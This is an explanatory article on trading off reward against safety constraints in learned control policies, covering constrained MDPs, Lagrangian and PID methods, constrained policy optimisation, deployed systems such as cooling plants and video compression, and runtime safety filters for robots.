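# Trading Off Reward and Safety Constraints in Deployed Learned Policies

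## What is traded off when a learned policy is deployed?

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a computer has derived from data or from trial and error. It is whatever rule scored well in training, unlike the rules in older control systems, which engineers wrote themselves. Learned policies run cooling plants, bid in advertising auctions, drive cars and answer questions in chatbots. The people who deploy them want to maximize some benefit, such as energy saved, trips completed or requests answered, while keeping some harm within bounds. Tighter bounds usually reduce the benefit. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm adjusts a policy to raise a numerical score over a long series of decisions.

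### A cooling plant

Many large buildings cool their air with chilled water. A chiller, which is a refrigeration machine, cools the water to a target temperature, or setpoint, which might be 42°F (a little under 6°C). Pumps then carry the water to coils, where it takes heat and moisture out of the air. Raising the setpoint by half a degree saves electricity but leaves the air slightly warmer and damper, and past some point the people in the building notice. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy that made choices of this kind at two real sites. A simplified version of their plant illustrates the field's basic terms.

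The *policy* maps what the system observes to what it does. In the plant that Luo and colleagues describe, the policy takes in about fifty sensor readings every five minutes and outputs twelve settings. The *reward* is the number that training maximizes over time, here the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. The *cost* is a second number that counts harm. Suppose it rises by one for every step in which some room is hotter than 76°F. The *limit*, also called a threshold or budget, is the most cost the operator allows, say three hot steps a day. A *violation* occurs when the cost exceeds its limit or when something forbidden outright happens, such as water freezing inside the chiller.

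A policy that switched the chiller off permanently would earn the highest possible reward, while one that kept the water as cold as the machine could make it would have no hot steps but save no energy. The policies worth considering lie between these extremes, and the limit on hot steps determines how far the operator may go towards switching the chiller off.

### The constrained Markov decision process

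The standard mathematical statement of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit its foundations to a 1999 work by Eitan Altman. Among all available policies, find the one that will

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and the cost at each step, and d is the limit. E is the average over all random factors, such as the weather and how many people come to work. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ set to 1 and a run lasting one day, the second line means that hot steps must average no more than d a day. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state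 and the action taken, which real plants satisfy roughly at best.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, solves a small example exactly. An operator has an engine with either low or high mileage and decides at each step whether to keep or replace it. A constraint limits replacement to a fifth of the steps, with later steps counting for less. Replacing the engine whenever its mileage is high would exceed this limit. The best deterministic policy within the limit never replaces the engine and earns a total reward of 3.45. A policy that replaces a high-mileage engine with a probability of about 41 percent reaches the limit exactly and earns 4.67.

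So the best policy under a limit may have to choose between actions at random, which is easier to accept when it controls engines than when it treats patients. In the example, raising the allowance from 0.20 to 0.21 adds about 0.06 to the reward, or roughly 6.1 per unit of allowance. Mathematicians call this rate the Lagrange multiplier, and many training methods search for it.

### Four ways to stay within a limit

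The limit in this model applies to an average, but people who ask a system to stay within a limit often mean something stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, collects seven mathematical versions of this requirement. In practice, these reduce to three interpretations, and engineering adds a fourth.

Two imaginary plants show how much the readings differ. Plant A has three hot steps every day. Plant B has none on nineteen days out of twenty, then sixty hot steps, or five hours of heat, on the twentieth.

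If the limit is three hot steps a day *on average*, both plants pass, since sixty hot steps over twenty days average three a day. This is how the constrained Markov decision process defines the limit, and it is the definition researchers use most. It suits harms that add up, like wear on a machine, but it gives the tenants of plant B little protection on the twentieth day.

A limit that must hold *with high probability* caps the chance that a run contains any forbidden state. If the operator accepts hot steps on one day in twenty, plant B passes and plant A, which has them every day, fails. Changing how the limit is read can therefore reverse the verdict on two policies with the same average. Wachi and colleagues describe this version as hard to solve directly, and most work on it uses approximations. A common one caps the *expected number* of forbidden steps at the same figure, here 0.05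 a day. The chance of at least one such step can never exceed the expected number of them, so any policy that meets the substitute limit also meets the original. But the substitute can be much stricter than necessary. Plant B meets the original limit, yet it averages three hot steps a day, which is sixty times what the substitute allows.

Both plants fail a limit that must hold at every step. Such a limit is a hard constraint, while a soft constraint is one that a system may break for a penalty or within some tolerance. Kushwaha and colleagues give as examples of hard constraints the limits on a robot's joint torque, a car's distance from an obstacle, and a drug's dose, where a single breach can wreck the machine or injure someone. Even "every step" is ambiguous, because one of the versions that Wachi and colleagues list bounds only the average cost at each step, while others require the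 bound to hold with certainty. A cap on the day's total that must hold with certainty can also become a step-by-step rule if the software tracks how much of the allowance remains and rules out any step that would exceed it.

Under the fourth reading, *never, by construction*, the system's design prevents the policy from violating the constraint. If the software only offers the policy setpoints between 40°F and 48°F, then no policy, however badly trained, can order water at 55°F. The every-step reading also requires that the constraint always hold, but it doesn't guarantee that a given policy will satisfy it.

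Stricter readings of a safety limit usually lower the reward. Wachi and colleagues note that policies trained under limits that must hold with certainty tend to be safer but perform worse, because they have to avoid situations that would turn out badly only occasionally. They leave the choice of reading to the application. That seems right, but it means that readers learn little from a statement such as "the policy respects its safety limit" unless they know which reading was meant.

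### Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

Software can guarantee a limit on a policy's *actions*, because the policy's output passes through the software before it reaches the equipment. But whether *outcomes* stay within a limit also depends on what happens afterwards, which the software can only predict.

Luo and colleagues had two kinds of limits in the same plant, with 59 on the settings the policy could choose and 24 on later sensor readings. The limits on settings had to hold without exception, and the policy met them by considering only valid settings. The team concluded that they could not guarantee the limits on sensor readings. Instead, they trained a model to predict the highest or lowest value each reading would reach over the period ahead, and the policy discarded any setting predicted to break a limit. Keeping the readings within their limits therefore depended on the accuracy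 of the model's predictions.

The model could be wrong in several ways. The old controller had followed fixed rules, so many of its settings barely changed in the historical records, and a model trained on those records would often predict from the weather and load alone. Such a model can fit past data well but be useless for judging the effect of a warmer setpoint. The team caught this by moving a 42°F setpoint half a degree up or down in the model and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. Sensors also drifted out of calibration, which shifts both the prediction and the measurement used to check it.

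In some situations, the 59 action limits together left no valid setting, and the team had to go back to the facility managers to find out which limits they really needed. The managers could tell immediately whether a given situation was acceptable, but it was much harder to list every unacceptable situation in advance in a form that software could use. An action limit also protects people only to the extent that someone has understood how the action leads to harm. For example, a cap on the setpoint keeps the water cold but doesn't guarantee that the top floor stays cool in a heatwave.

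A policy needs to be told about the safety limits even when a second system, or watchdog, checks its actions. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) notes that designers often add a watchdog to a learned controller, and warns that a policy trained without information about the limits may come to rely on the watchdog routinely.

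### One number or two

Instead of keeping the cost separate, an engineer could subtract a penalty for each hot step from the energy reward and train on the result. Kushwaha and colleagues give the usual objection, which is that somebody has to choose the size of the penalty, and a penalty alone does not guarantee that the policy will respect any particular limit. If the penalty is too small, the policy will overheat the building whenever the gain in energy reward exceeds the penalty. With a separate limit, the operator sets the acceptable amount of harm, and training has to find the policy with the highest reward within that limit.

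Dulac-Arnold and colleagues show the difficulty on simulated tasks, in which a policy balances a pole on a cart or makes a robot walk. They combined the task reward with a count of satisfied safety constraints and varied the weight between them. As the weight on safety rose, the policies soon began to take the constraints into account, but too much weight quickly ruined task performance. They could identify the useful range only by training at many different weights. They also recommend reporting each component separately, even when training uses the sum, because the total doesn't show which compromise the policy has made.

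Luo and colleagues also found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. Facility managers know what temperature is too warm, but few could say how many kilowatt-hours it is worth using to avoid 15 minutes above it.

One argument for using a single reward is that real limits are often less absolute than they look. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that an operator may gladly allow a small violation in return for a large improvement. A fixed limit rules out that exchange, while a penalty in the reward allows it. Under suitable conditions, a penalty of exactly the right size leads to the same policy as the limit, or to a mixture of policies that achieves the same result. In practice, the choice between the two approaches depends on whether people can state how much harm they will accept or the rate at which they would trade harm for improvement.

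Some companies can state the exchange rate between their objectives. Rawat describes DeepStock, the policy that decides how much stock Alibaba orders for its Tmall shopping site. Its reward combines the share of days on which a product is sold out with the time that goods sit in the warehouse, and it treats one percentage point fewer sold-out days as worth about two days less in storage. Both quantities are the company's own losses, so setting the rate is an ordinary business judgement. Facebook's Horizon system, which decides whether to send a notification, also trains on a single weighted sum, with a penalty for each message sent. But a separate controller in effect limits the volume of notifications by adjusting the sending threshold to keep the volume close to the previous system's.

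### What companies have put into service

Rawat's chapter on field use is the most careful public inventory of reinforcement learning used outside simulators. It finds few applications, and even fewer with adequate documentation. The learned component typically controls one narrow part of a system that the company already ran.

| System | What the learned part sets | What stays in charge | Gain over the previous version |
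|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | One of several lists of candidate videos | A separate model that ranks the combined list | 0.85% more watch time |
| Meta advertising | A couple of dozen parameters in a bidding formula | The formula itself | 0.16–0.17% on the platform's performance measure |
| DiDi ride-hailing | Estimates of what a driver's future location is worth | The existing method for matching drivers to orders | 1.3% more driver income |
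| YouTube video compression | One quality setting per frame | The rest of the encoder | 4% fewer bits, on part of live traffic |
| China Lodging Group hotels | The average discount | An optimiser that allots rooms to types of customer | 11.8% more revenue per available room |

These deployments are deliberately narrow. An under-trained bidding policy at Meta could lose millions of dollars within hours, so the company trained on recorded data and deployed only the tuned parameters of a formula it already trusted. Rawat advises firms to keep the current controller available as a fallback, and the cooling policy returned control to the building's older rules when it found no safe action. DeepStock is the main exception, since it manages replenishment for more than a million product-warehouse combinations, but it also builds on a classical stock-ordering rule that its operators can read.

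Rawat puts the gains measured against live controls at between a fraction of a percent and a few percent. Some entries in the survey are well above that, including the hotels and the two cooling trials, which saved 9 and 13 percent. Most of the large figures come from small or short tests: five hotels, two cooling sites, and a single week of new products on Alibaba's Taobao. Gains at the largest scale are small, partly because the learned policies had to beat systems that were already good. Even a gain of a sixth of a percent is worthwhile, though, across fifty billion advertising impressions a week.

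Some of these systems did not have to give up safety for reward. On about three thousand test clips, the standard video encoder exceeded its target size on 64 percent, while a learned policy did so on 20 percent and needed nearly 5 percent fewer bits for the same picture quality. When an old system is far from the best achievable, a better one can improve both safety and reward, and the trade-off begins only when no such improvement is left. It is hard to judge how often this happens, because companies document rewards more fully than constraints. Rawat notes that the published account of YouTube's recommendations reports no explicit guardrails on safety, quality or diversity.

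Several important fields are missing from Rawat's inventory. Medicine does not appear, and finance appears only through tests on historical trading data. Rawat explains that people in these fields cannot cheaply or safely experiment on live decisions, often cannot assign decisions at random, and lack the fast, plentiful feedback that websites provide. The survey gives the same explanation for robotics, but the evidence there is weaker because Rawat excluded robotics at the outset as a subject covered by other surveys. Its absence reflects that choice of scope and is not evidence of how many learned policies are at work in robots. Rawat includes language models only as a case of reinforcement learning used during training, because the released model no longer learns as it runs.

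The inventory also includes only cases that a public primary source confirms. It leaves out the cooling of Google's own data centres for lack of a source showing that a reinforcement-learning controller ran there. Luo and colleagues, several of them at Google, do describe their algorithm as similar to the one used in those data centres. Almost all the confirmed cases come from a few very large technology companies, which have enough traffic to measure a tiny gain and the engineers to build the necessary logging. The hotel chain is the only operator outside the technology industry, and it made deployment possible by reducing the policy's output to a single discount that its managers could understand.

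## How is the balance between reward and safety set in training?

Training sets most of the balance between reward and safety before a policy is deployed. The operator specifies a penalty for harm, a limit on harm, or an order of priorities, and the algorithm searches for a policy to match, usually in a simulator. Two hypothetical policies show how the main methods differ.

### Two policies and one limit

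Policy A earns a reward of 100 per run at a safety cost of 40. Policy B earns 70 at a cost of 10. The limit on average cost is 25, so A breaks it and B leaves 15 units of the allowance unused. An operator can toss a coin before each run to choose between them, which gives an average cost of 25 and an average reward of 85. No other mixture does better, because a larger share of A breaks the limit and a smaller share earns less.

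Raising the limit to 26 would let the operator use A on about 53 percent of runs, and the average reward would rise to 86. One more unit of allowed cost raises the average reward by one unit, so the Lagrange multiplier is 1.

The average cost of this mixture is 25, but half the runs still have a cost of 40. If the limit of 25 applied to every run instead of the average, only B would qualify, and the reward would drop by 15 units to 70.

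### A fixed price for harm

The simplest method is the single number described earlier, reward minus a penalty for cost. Write R(π) for the average total reward of a policy π, C(π) for its average total cost and w for the penalty weight. Training then tries to

maximise R(π) − w·C(π)

Policy A scores 100 − 40w and policy B scores 70 − 10w, where w is the weight on the safety penalty. A scores higher when w is below 1, and B scores higher when w is above 1. At exactly 1, A, B and every mixture of them score the same, so training does not favor the half-and-half mixture that the operator wants. Even if the weight is raised slowly, the policy jumps from A to B.

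The same jump can occur in real training. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) tried four penalty weights on tasks built from the video game Doom, in which the policy sees only the screen. In Remedy Rush, it collects health items and should leave harmful ones alone. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving enemies with neutral bystanders nearby. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave and should avoid long falls. The table gives the average cost per one-minute episode.

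| Penalty weight | Remedy Rush (harmful items) | Collateral Damage (bystanders killed) | Precipice Plunge (health lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.5 | 41.3 | 408 |
| 0.5 | 23.1 | 33.2 | 399 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 24.6 | 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.03 | 8.6 | 1.2 |

A weight of 2 made the policy in Remedy Rush so cautious that it collected almost nothing, but with the same weight in Collateral Damage, more than eight bystanders still died per episode. In the cave, the cost fell sharply somewhere between weights of 0.5 and 1, and none of the four weights produced a compromise between reward and safety.

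The rewards reported beside these costs may be inflated. At a weight of 0.1, the reported reward on the cave task is 610, but a policy that ignores cost and leaps straight to the bottom earns only 243. The excess is almost exactly nine-tenths of the cost, as it would be if the software had subtracted a tenth of the cost in training and then added the full cost back when reporting the reward. If so, the true reward was about 242 at the two low weights and about 200 at the two high ones.

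An arbitrarily chosen weight can do very well. In the benchmark's main results, a weight of 1 that the team chose this way earned a reward of 238 in the cave at a cost below 1, the highest reward of any method that stayed within the cost limit. But a weight's success on one task is weak evidence that it will work on another.

Another version charges only for cost above the limit d:

maximise R(π) − w·max(0, C(π) − d)

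With w at 2, policy A now scores 100 − 2 × 15 = 70, policy B also scores 70, and the mixture scores 85 because it sits exactly at the limit and incurs no penalty. This penalty gives the right answer if the weight is large enough. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey state in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the weight must be at least as large as the multiplier at the best solution. At a weight of 0.5, policy A would score highest, at 92.5.

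Nobody knows the multiplier in advance, and compensating with a huge weight also amplifies errors in the estimates that training relies on, as Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO*. Hazra and colleagues object that this kind of penalty gives the policy no reason to stay clear of the limit until it has crossed it. They replace the penalty's sharp corner at the limit with a smooth curve that gives a small bonus for staying inside and soon levels off. With a weight of 2 and the curve they use for running robots, the two-policy example would settle at a cost of about 24.65. The bonus thus creates a thin safety margin, but they warn that too large a bonus produces a policy that stays safe by never reaching its goal.

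### A price that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method lets the algorithm search for the price. It replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier λ, which is never negative, and alternates between two steps. In one step the policy improves on the objective

R(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

and in the other the multiplier moves in proportion to the gap between the measured cost and the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C(π) − d))

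The step size η is small. While cost exceeds the limit d, the multiplier rises and training penalizes harm more heavily. When cost falls below d, the multiplier drops and training shifts weight back toward reward. The operator has to specify only d.

In the example of the two policies, suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 0.01, the values that Tomilin and colleagues used. Training first selects policy A, whose cost is 15 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.15 a round and reaches 1.05 after seven rounds. Leaving out the term λd, which is the same for both, A now scores 58 and B scores 59.5, so training switches to B. B's cost is 15 under the limit, so the multiplier falls back to 0.90 and training switches back to A. From then on the two alternate. Averaged over rounds, the reward is 85 and the cost is 25, which matches the theory. But training has to stop at some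 round, and the operator then receives either A or B.

Neural networks change gradually instead of switching outright, so the swings are smoother in practice, but they have the same cause. The multiplier responds to past constraint violations, so it is too low when a violation begins and too high after it ends. As a result, the policy alternates between unsafe and overly cautious behavior.

A common remedy borrows from the thermostat. A proportional-integral-derivative controller, or PID controller, is the standard device for holding a temperature or a speed at its target, and it adds up three responses to the error e = C(π) − d:

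λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·(sum of past e) + K_D·(latest change in e))

The constants K set the strength of each term. The middle term alone is essentially the ordinary Lagrangian update, which builds up slowly and falls slowly. The term in e acts immediately and vanishes as soon as cost returns to the limit. The last term raises the multiplier when cost is rising fast, even if cost has not yet reached the limit.

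Whether the damping helps depends on the task. Tomilin and colleagues judged the PID version the most effective of the methods they tried on Doom. In Remedy Rush it earned a reward of 38.2 at a cost of 4.9, while the plain Lagrangian method earned 36.4 at 5.3. In Collateral Damage the PID version earned 43.3 and the plain version 29.1. Belouadah and colleagues compared the same two methods on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. The PID version earned more on a running cheetah, 2,798 against 1,841. But on a small robot driving to a series of goals around hazards, it earned only 6.4, while the plain version earned 21.8 at a lower cost. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, ran seven safety methods on eight simulated robot tasks and found that none was best on every task. An engineer who chooses a method from published rankings will therefore probably need to test it again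 on their own system.

Belouadah and colleagues address the lag by adding an extra term to the multiplier whenever the policy is over its limit. The term grows with the size of the violation and shrinks where cost responds sharply to small changes in the policy, since a large correction there would overshoot. They also propose ways to measure the swings that a final score hides. *Violation frequency* is the share of rounds after the first 30 percent of training in which average cost is above the limit. *Time to safety* is the number of rounds from the start of a violation to the recovery, and *reward preservation* is how much of its reward the policy keeps during that time.

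Their method recovered quickly by these measures and kept nearly all its reward. For a simulated humanoid, recovery took 2.3 rounds where cost responded weakly to changes in the policy and 6.2 where it responded strongly. On the cheetah, however, it finished with a reward of 2,008, well below the PID version's. The measures are useful to anyone who trains on real equipment, where every bad round does damage. They are less informative about the finished policy, and they have the same weakness as the average. A round counts as safe if its *average* cost is within the limit, so the coin-toss mixture of A and B would have a violation frequency of zero.

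### Limiting every update

Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, does without a slowly adapting price. At each round it looks only at policies close to the current one and solves a small constrained problem among them:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d and distance(π_k, π) ≤ δ

Here π_k is the current policy and δ is the largest permitted change. The distance measures how differently the two policies choose actions. The algorithm cannot run every candidate policy, so it estimates their reward and cost from data that the current policy produced. The distance has to be small because those estimates are good only for policies that behave like the current one.

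The algorithm collects runs with the current policy and estimates which adjustments would increase reward and which would reduce cost. It treats the changes in reward and cost as linear and the distance between the old and new policies as quadratic, then solves the resulting problem. It shortens the step until the data show that the new policy is close enough to the old one and its estimated cost is acceptable. If no nearby policy meets the cost limit, the algorithm ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as possible until the policy is back within the limit. This is called a recovery step.

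In theory, this keeps the policy within its limit at every round, but the linear approximations are inexact and the data are noisy, so the policy can exceed the limit. In Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, constrained policy optimisation finished above the cost limit of 25 on three of four navigation tasks, with costs of 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3.

A subtler weakness of the recovery step is that it can permanently steer training away from the best policy. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) show this in *SB-TRPO* with a tiny problem. It is like a robot that has to go through a door to reach its goal, where one action behind the door is safe and another may do harm. The best policy is to go through and take the safe action. But a robot that has not yet learned which action is safe can also reduce the expected harm by staying away from the door. Wagner and colleagues prove that when the limit on expected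 harm is zero, the robot will never enter more often than it did at the start, however long training lasts.

One alternative requires each update to achieve only part of the cost reduction possible within the permitted policy change (75 percent in the main experiments) and uses the remaining room to improve reward. At 100 percent, the rule becomes constrained policy optimisation.

### What happens when the limit moves

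Training at several limits with any of these methods can show how reward trades off against safety. On the easiest level of the Doom tasks, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy ran the Lagrangian method with one limit looser than their default and one tighter. Costs rose and fell with the limit, and policies earned less reward under tighter limits, though in some tasks the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in the limit.

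The amount of reward lost to safety also varies greatly between tasks. Under the default limits, the PID version cut cost by roughly 90 percent in each of three tasks, compared with a policy that ignored cost. Reward fell by 5 percent in Precipice Plunge, 25 percent in Remedy Rush and 45 percent in Collateral Damage. The cave in Precipice Plunge has a staircase, so a careful policy still reaches the bottom, but more slowly. In Collateral Damage, there is no safe way to fire a rocket into a crowd, so a careful policy often has to hold its fire.

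Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of limits in *OmniPiano*. They trained simulated robot hands to play piano from a score, with a cost for drawing too much power. For four hands playing one piece, they limited this cost to 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 or 144 per performance. The piece lasts 720 control steps, so the limits range from 0.6 to 20 percent of the number of steps. They trained each of two algorithms three times at every limit.

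With constrained policy optimisation, the two strict limits gave lower reward and less accurate playing than the two loose ones, as expected. The other algorithm, CUP, improves the policy for reward and then projects it back towards the limit. It showed no such pattern, and its playing was least accurate at the loosest limit. Loosening the limit can't make the best possible policy worse, since every policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. The result must therefore reflect how training went, and with only three runs per limit, some of it may be chance. Both algorithms also finished above the strictest limit of 4.32, so setting a limit doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will meet it, and someone has to measure whether it does.

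The trade-off also depended on the kind of harm being limited. When Xu and colleagues restricted the range of the finger joints instead of the power, constrained policy optimisation reduced the constraint cost without losing any reward or accuracy compared with unrestricted training. Bending the fingers less apparently didn't hurt the playing, whereas striking keys takes power. Operators should therefore expect the effect on reward to differ between limits.

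### Where the limit of 25 comes from

Much of the research on these methods uses the same cost limit, 25. Belouadah and colleagues use it on all nine of their tasks. Hazra and colleagues use it for robots that must not run too fast and for robots that must steer round hazards, and *CRAX* calls a policy safe when its cost per episode stays below that limit. Wagner and colleagues give 25 as the typical example of a positive limit and associate it with Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, a set of test tasks that OpenAI released in 2019.

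These studies present the cost limit of 25 as an experimental setting and do not derive it from the harm it represents. If there was an original reason for choosing 25, they do not repeat it, and one reason probably could not justify all its uses. When each bad step has a cost of one, a limit of 25 allows bad steps for 2.5 percent of a 1,000-step episode. But in *CRAX* some costs count steps and others grow with how far the robot strays into a hazard or above a permitted height, so 25 units represent different amounts of harm in different tasks.

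Newer benchmarks openly use limits chosen for convenience. The Doom team chose its limits by experiment, to make the tasks hard while leaving some margin for error. Xu and colleagues set theirs at 2 or 5 percent of the length of the piece, depending on how they count the cost. Such limits are reasonable for comparing algorithms, which requires a common target of moderate difficulty. But a policy counts as safe on these benchmarks if it keeps harm below a set level, without anyone having judged whether that level is acceptable. An operator who reuses the code with its default limit has the same problem.

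### A limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues argue that where a violation means catastrophe, no amount of it is acceptable, and that any positive limit confuses what the designer wants with a setting that makes training easier. They would set the limit at zero and leave the algorithm to handle the harder training problem. Since costs are never negative, an average cost of zero means that violations have zero probability, so a zero limit on the average also covers each single run.

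They support the argument by retraining the older methods with a limit of 15 instead of 0. On the easier tasks, the policies used up the new allowance and became much less safe, but gained hardly any reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly declined.

Most methods, however, handle a cost limit of zero badly. Cost can never be below the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier can never fall. If it starts too low, the policy stays unsafe for a long time, and if it climbs too high, it stays there. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy saw the effects in versions of the Doom tasks where any violation ends the episode or wipes out the policy's progress. The Lagrangian method earned almost no reward in five of six tasks, because the policy stopped taking the risks it would have learned from. In the sixth, the cave, it learned to reach the bottom without any harmful falls. They suggest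 lowering the limit to zero in stages during training, but left that for others to test.

The method that Wagner and colleagues designed for this purpose does better, though it does not reach zero violations either. They report the share of episodes without any violation, which is more informative than average cost. On a task where a car-like robot drives in circles, 99 percent of episodes had no violations. Constrained policy optimisation matched that figure but got only about an eighth of the reward. On the hardest version of a task where the robot drives to goals around hazards, only 68 percent of episodes were violation-free. Constrained policy optimisation reached 86 percent there, but its reward was negative, meaning that the robot moved away from its goals on balance. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at run time.

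The two teams even disagree about driverless cars, the standard example. Wagner and colleagues list them among the systems that must never break a speed or distance limit in critical zones. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy say that unpredictable pedestrians and imperfect sensors make perfect safety impossible for these cars, so the aim is to minimise unsafe behaviour. They reserve the limit of zero for systems such as nuclear reactors.

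Both can be right because they concern different kinds of violation. A car can always keep to a speed limit because it controls its own speed, but it cannot control whether someone steps into the road. A limit of zero is sensible where a useful policy with no violations exists, and it then accurately states the aim of training. Where no such policy exists, a limit of zero makes the problem unsolvable as stated, and the designer still has to decide how much risk to accept. Writing zero into the objective does not produce a policy with zero violations in either case, as the 68 percent figure shows.

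### Ranking safety before reward

A designer can also refuse to trade safety for reward at all. *Lexicographic ordering* compares policies on safety first and uses reward only to break ties. It ranks policy B above policy A because B has a cost of 10 and A has a cost of 40, regardless of A's extra reward. The rule needs no weight or multiplier, but it is extreme when applied literally. It would rank a third policy with a cost of 9.9 and a reward of 5 above B, although hardly anyone would give up 65 units of reward to reduce the cost by 0.1.

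The usual fix is to treat all policies within the limit as equally safe. Those policies are then ranked by reward, and safety takes priority only outside the limit. Some training methods work roughly this way. CRPO, for example, takes a step that improves reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step that reduces cost when it is not. The method of Wagner and colleagues also has a lexicographic goal. They prove that an idealised version, on problems with finitely many states and actions, reaches the lowest achievable cost and then the highest reward among the policies with that cost.

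Safety-first ranking has been used outside the laboratory since 2022, in video compression. That year, DeepMind researchers adapted MuZero, an algorithm known for learning chess and Go, to rate control, in which a video encoder decides how coarsely to store each frame. Coarser frames use fewer bits but look worse, and bits used on an early scene are unavailable for later ones. The reward is picture quality, and the limit is a target bitrate, the average number of bits per second that the finished video may use. The cost is the amount by which the video exceeds that target.

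A single Lagrange multiplier, the obvious tool, did not suit all videos because extra bits improve quality more in some videos than in others. An extra thousand bits may visibly improve a football match but make no difference to a lecture in front of a plain wall. A multiplier that limits the overshoot on one video is therefore too weak or too strong on another.

The team dropped the exchange rate and turned the task into a contest, the kind of problem MuZero was built for. Each time the policy encoded a video, its result competed with a record of its own past results on that video. If either result exceeded the target, the one with less overshoot won; otherwise, the one with higher quality won. The policy learned only from these wins and losses, and the record it had to beat rose as it improved.

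A win counts the same on a lecture as on a football match, so differences in scale between videos stop mattering. However, the policy learns nothing about margins. A result slightly over the target loses to one within it, even if the first looks much better. The policy is also judged against its own past results, so on a video where it has always overshot badly, it wins by overshooting a little less. The contest therefore drives overshoot down without guaranteeing that it reaches zero.

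The DeepMind team reported that the policy cut file size by an average of 6.28 percent at equal picture quality, compared with the standard encoder's own rate control, and that it kept to its limits better. Keeping to a limit doesn't necessarily mean aiming well, because an encoder can avoid overshooting by stopping well short and leaving permitted bits unused. On the part of YouTube's live traffic where the policy went into service, the saving was 4 percent. That figure measures only bits, so it doesn't show whether the policy also kept to its limits better there.

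## How are limits enforced while the policy is running?

Training produces a policy that keeps to its limits on average in conditions like those it trained in, but real machines also meet other conditions. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a walking policy exceeded its torque limits on the Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 motorised joints. The policy had trained with a method that can end a practice run early whenever the robot breaks a limit, but it still exceeded its torque limits 3.14 times a second in simulation and 8.97 times a second on the real robot.

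The same team took a publicly available policy for a Kinova robot arm and started the arm from the manufacturer's default posture, not the one it started from in training. The arm ran past a joint limit and its built-in protection shut it down. Limits can also change after training, for instance when someone moves a workbench, and retraining takes time. Engineers therefore put ordinary software between the policy and the motors.

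### Layers around a policy

The simplest layer is a clamp, which changes any command outside a fixed range to the nearest permitted value. A clamp is reliable and takes little computation, but it handles each command in isolation. When Muraccioli and colleagues commanded a simulated H1 to walk fast, 84 percent of its runs ended at a joint limit and the rest in a collision between parts of its own body, with or without torque clamping.

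A shield checks each proposed action against a rule and replaces any that the rule forbids. It suits policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as a driving policy that can brake, accelerate or change lane. Classifiers around language models do a related job on text. When commands are continuous, like speeds or torques, a safety filter can look for the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed.

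A fallback controller can enforce limits by taking over completely from the learned policy. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which engineers design a simple controller in advance and calculate a region of states within which it can keep the machine safe. The learned policy controls the machine while it is well inside that region, and the simple controller takes over near the edge. Commercial cooling systems have a similar rule for handing back control, with an added margin for uncertain predictions.

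### A control barrier filter by hand

Suppose a robot is moving towards a person who is standing still. Let h be the distance between them minus the smallest distance allowed. A control barrier filter requires that h shrink no faster than k times h:

rate of change of h ≥ −k·h

The engineer chooses the constant k. Since the person is not moving, h shrinks at exactly the robot's approach speed v, and the rule becomes

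v ≤ k·h

If the robot is 1.0 m from the person, the minimum distance is 0.5 m and k is 1 per second, then h is 0.5 m and the speed cap is 0.5 m/s. The filter reduces a request for 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s and passes a request for 0.3 m/s unchanged. The cap falls to 0.25 m/s at 0.75 m from the person and to zero at 0.5 m, so the robot slows smoothly instead of stopping abruptly.

A larger k makes the filter act later. With k at 2, the filter allows the requested 0.8 m/s until the robot is 0.9 m away, which saves time but requires harder braking.

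Real robots can't change speed instantly, because motors produce force and force produces acceleration. Muraccioli and colleagues therefore limit acceleration. In its simplest version, their rule for a distance or a joint angle is

acceleration towards the limit ≤ −k·v + (k²/4)·h

With k at 4 per second and a margin of half a metre, a robot approaching at 0.5 m/s may hold its speed but not increase it. At 0.8 m/s it must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more. A humanoid must satisfy many such inequalities at once, for every joint and for pairs of body parts that might collide. The software finds the closest permitted command by solving a small optimisation problem 400 times a second. On the H1, the whole calculation took about a third of a millisecond per cycle.

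### From a pain threshold to a speed limit

The half-metre in this example is invented, but the limits for factory robots that may touch people come from standards. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, sets the maximum force and pressure a robot may exert on each region of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the figures largely to a University of Mainz study, which measured the pressure at which pain begins at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which comes well before injury. For a blow lasting under half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force of a sustained squeeze, except on the skull and face.

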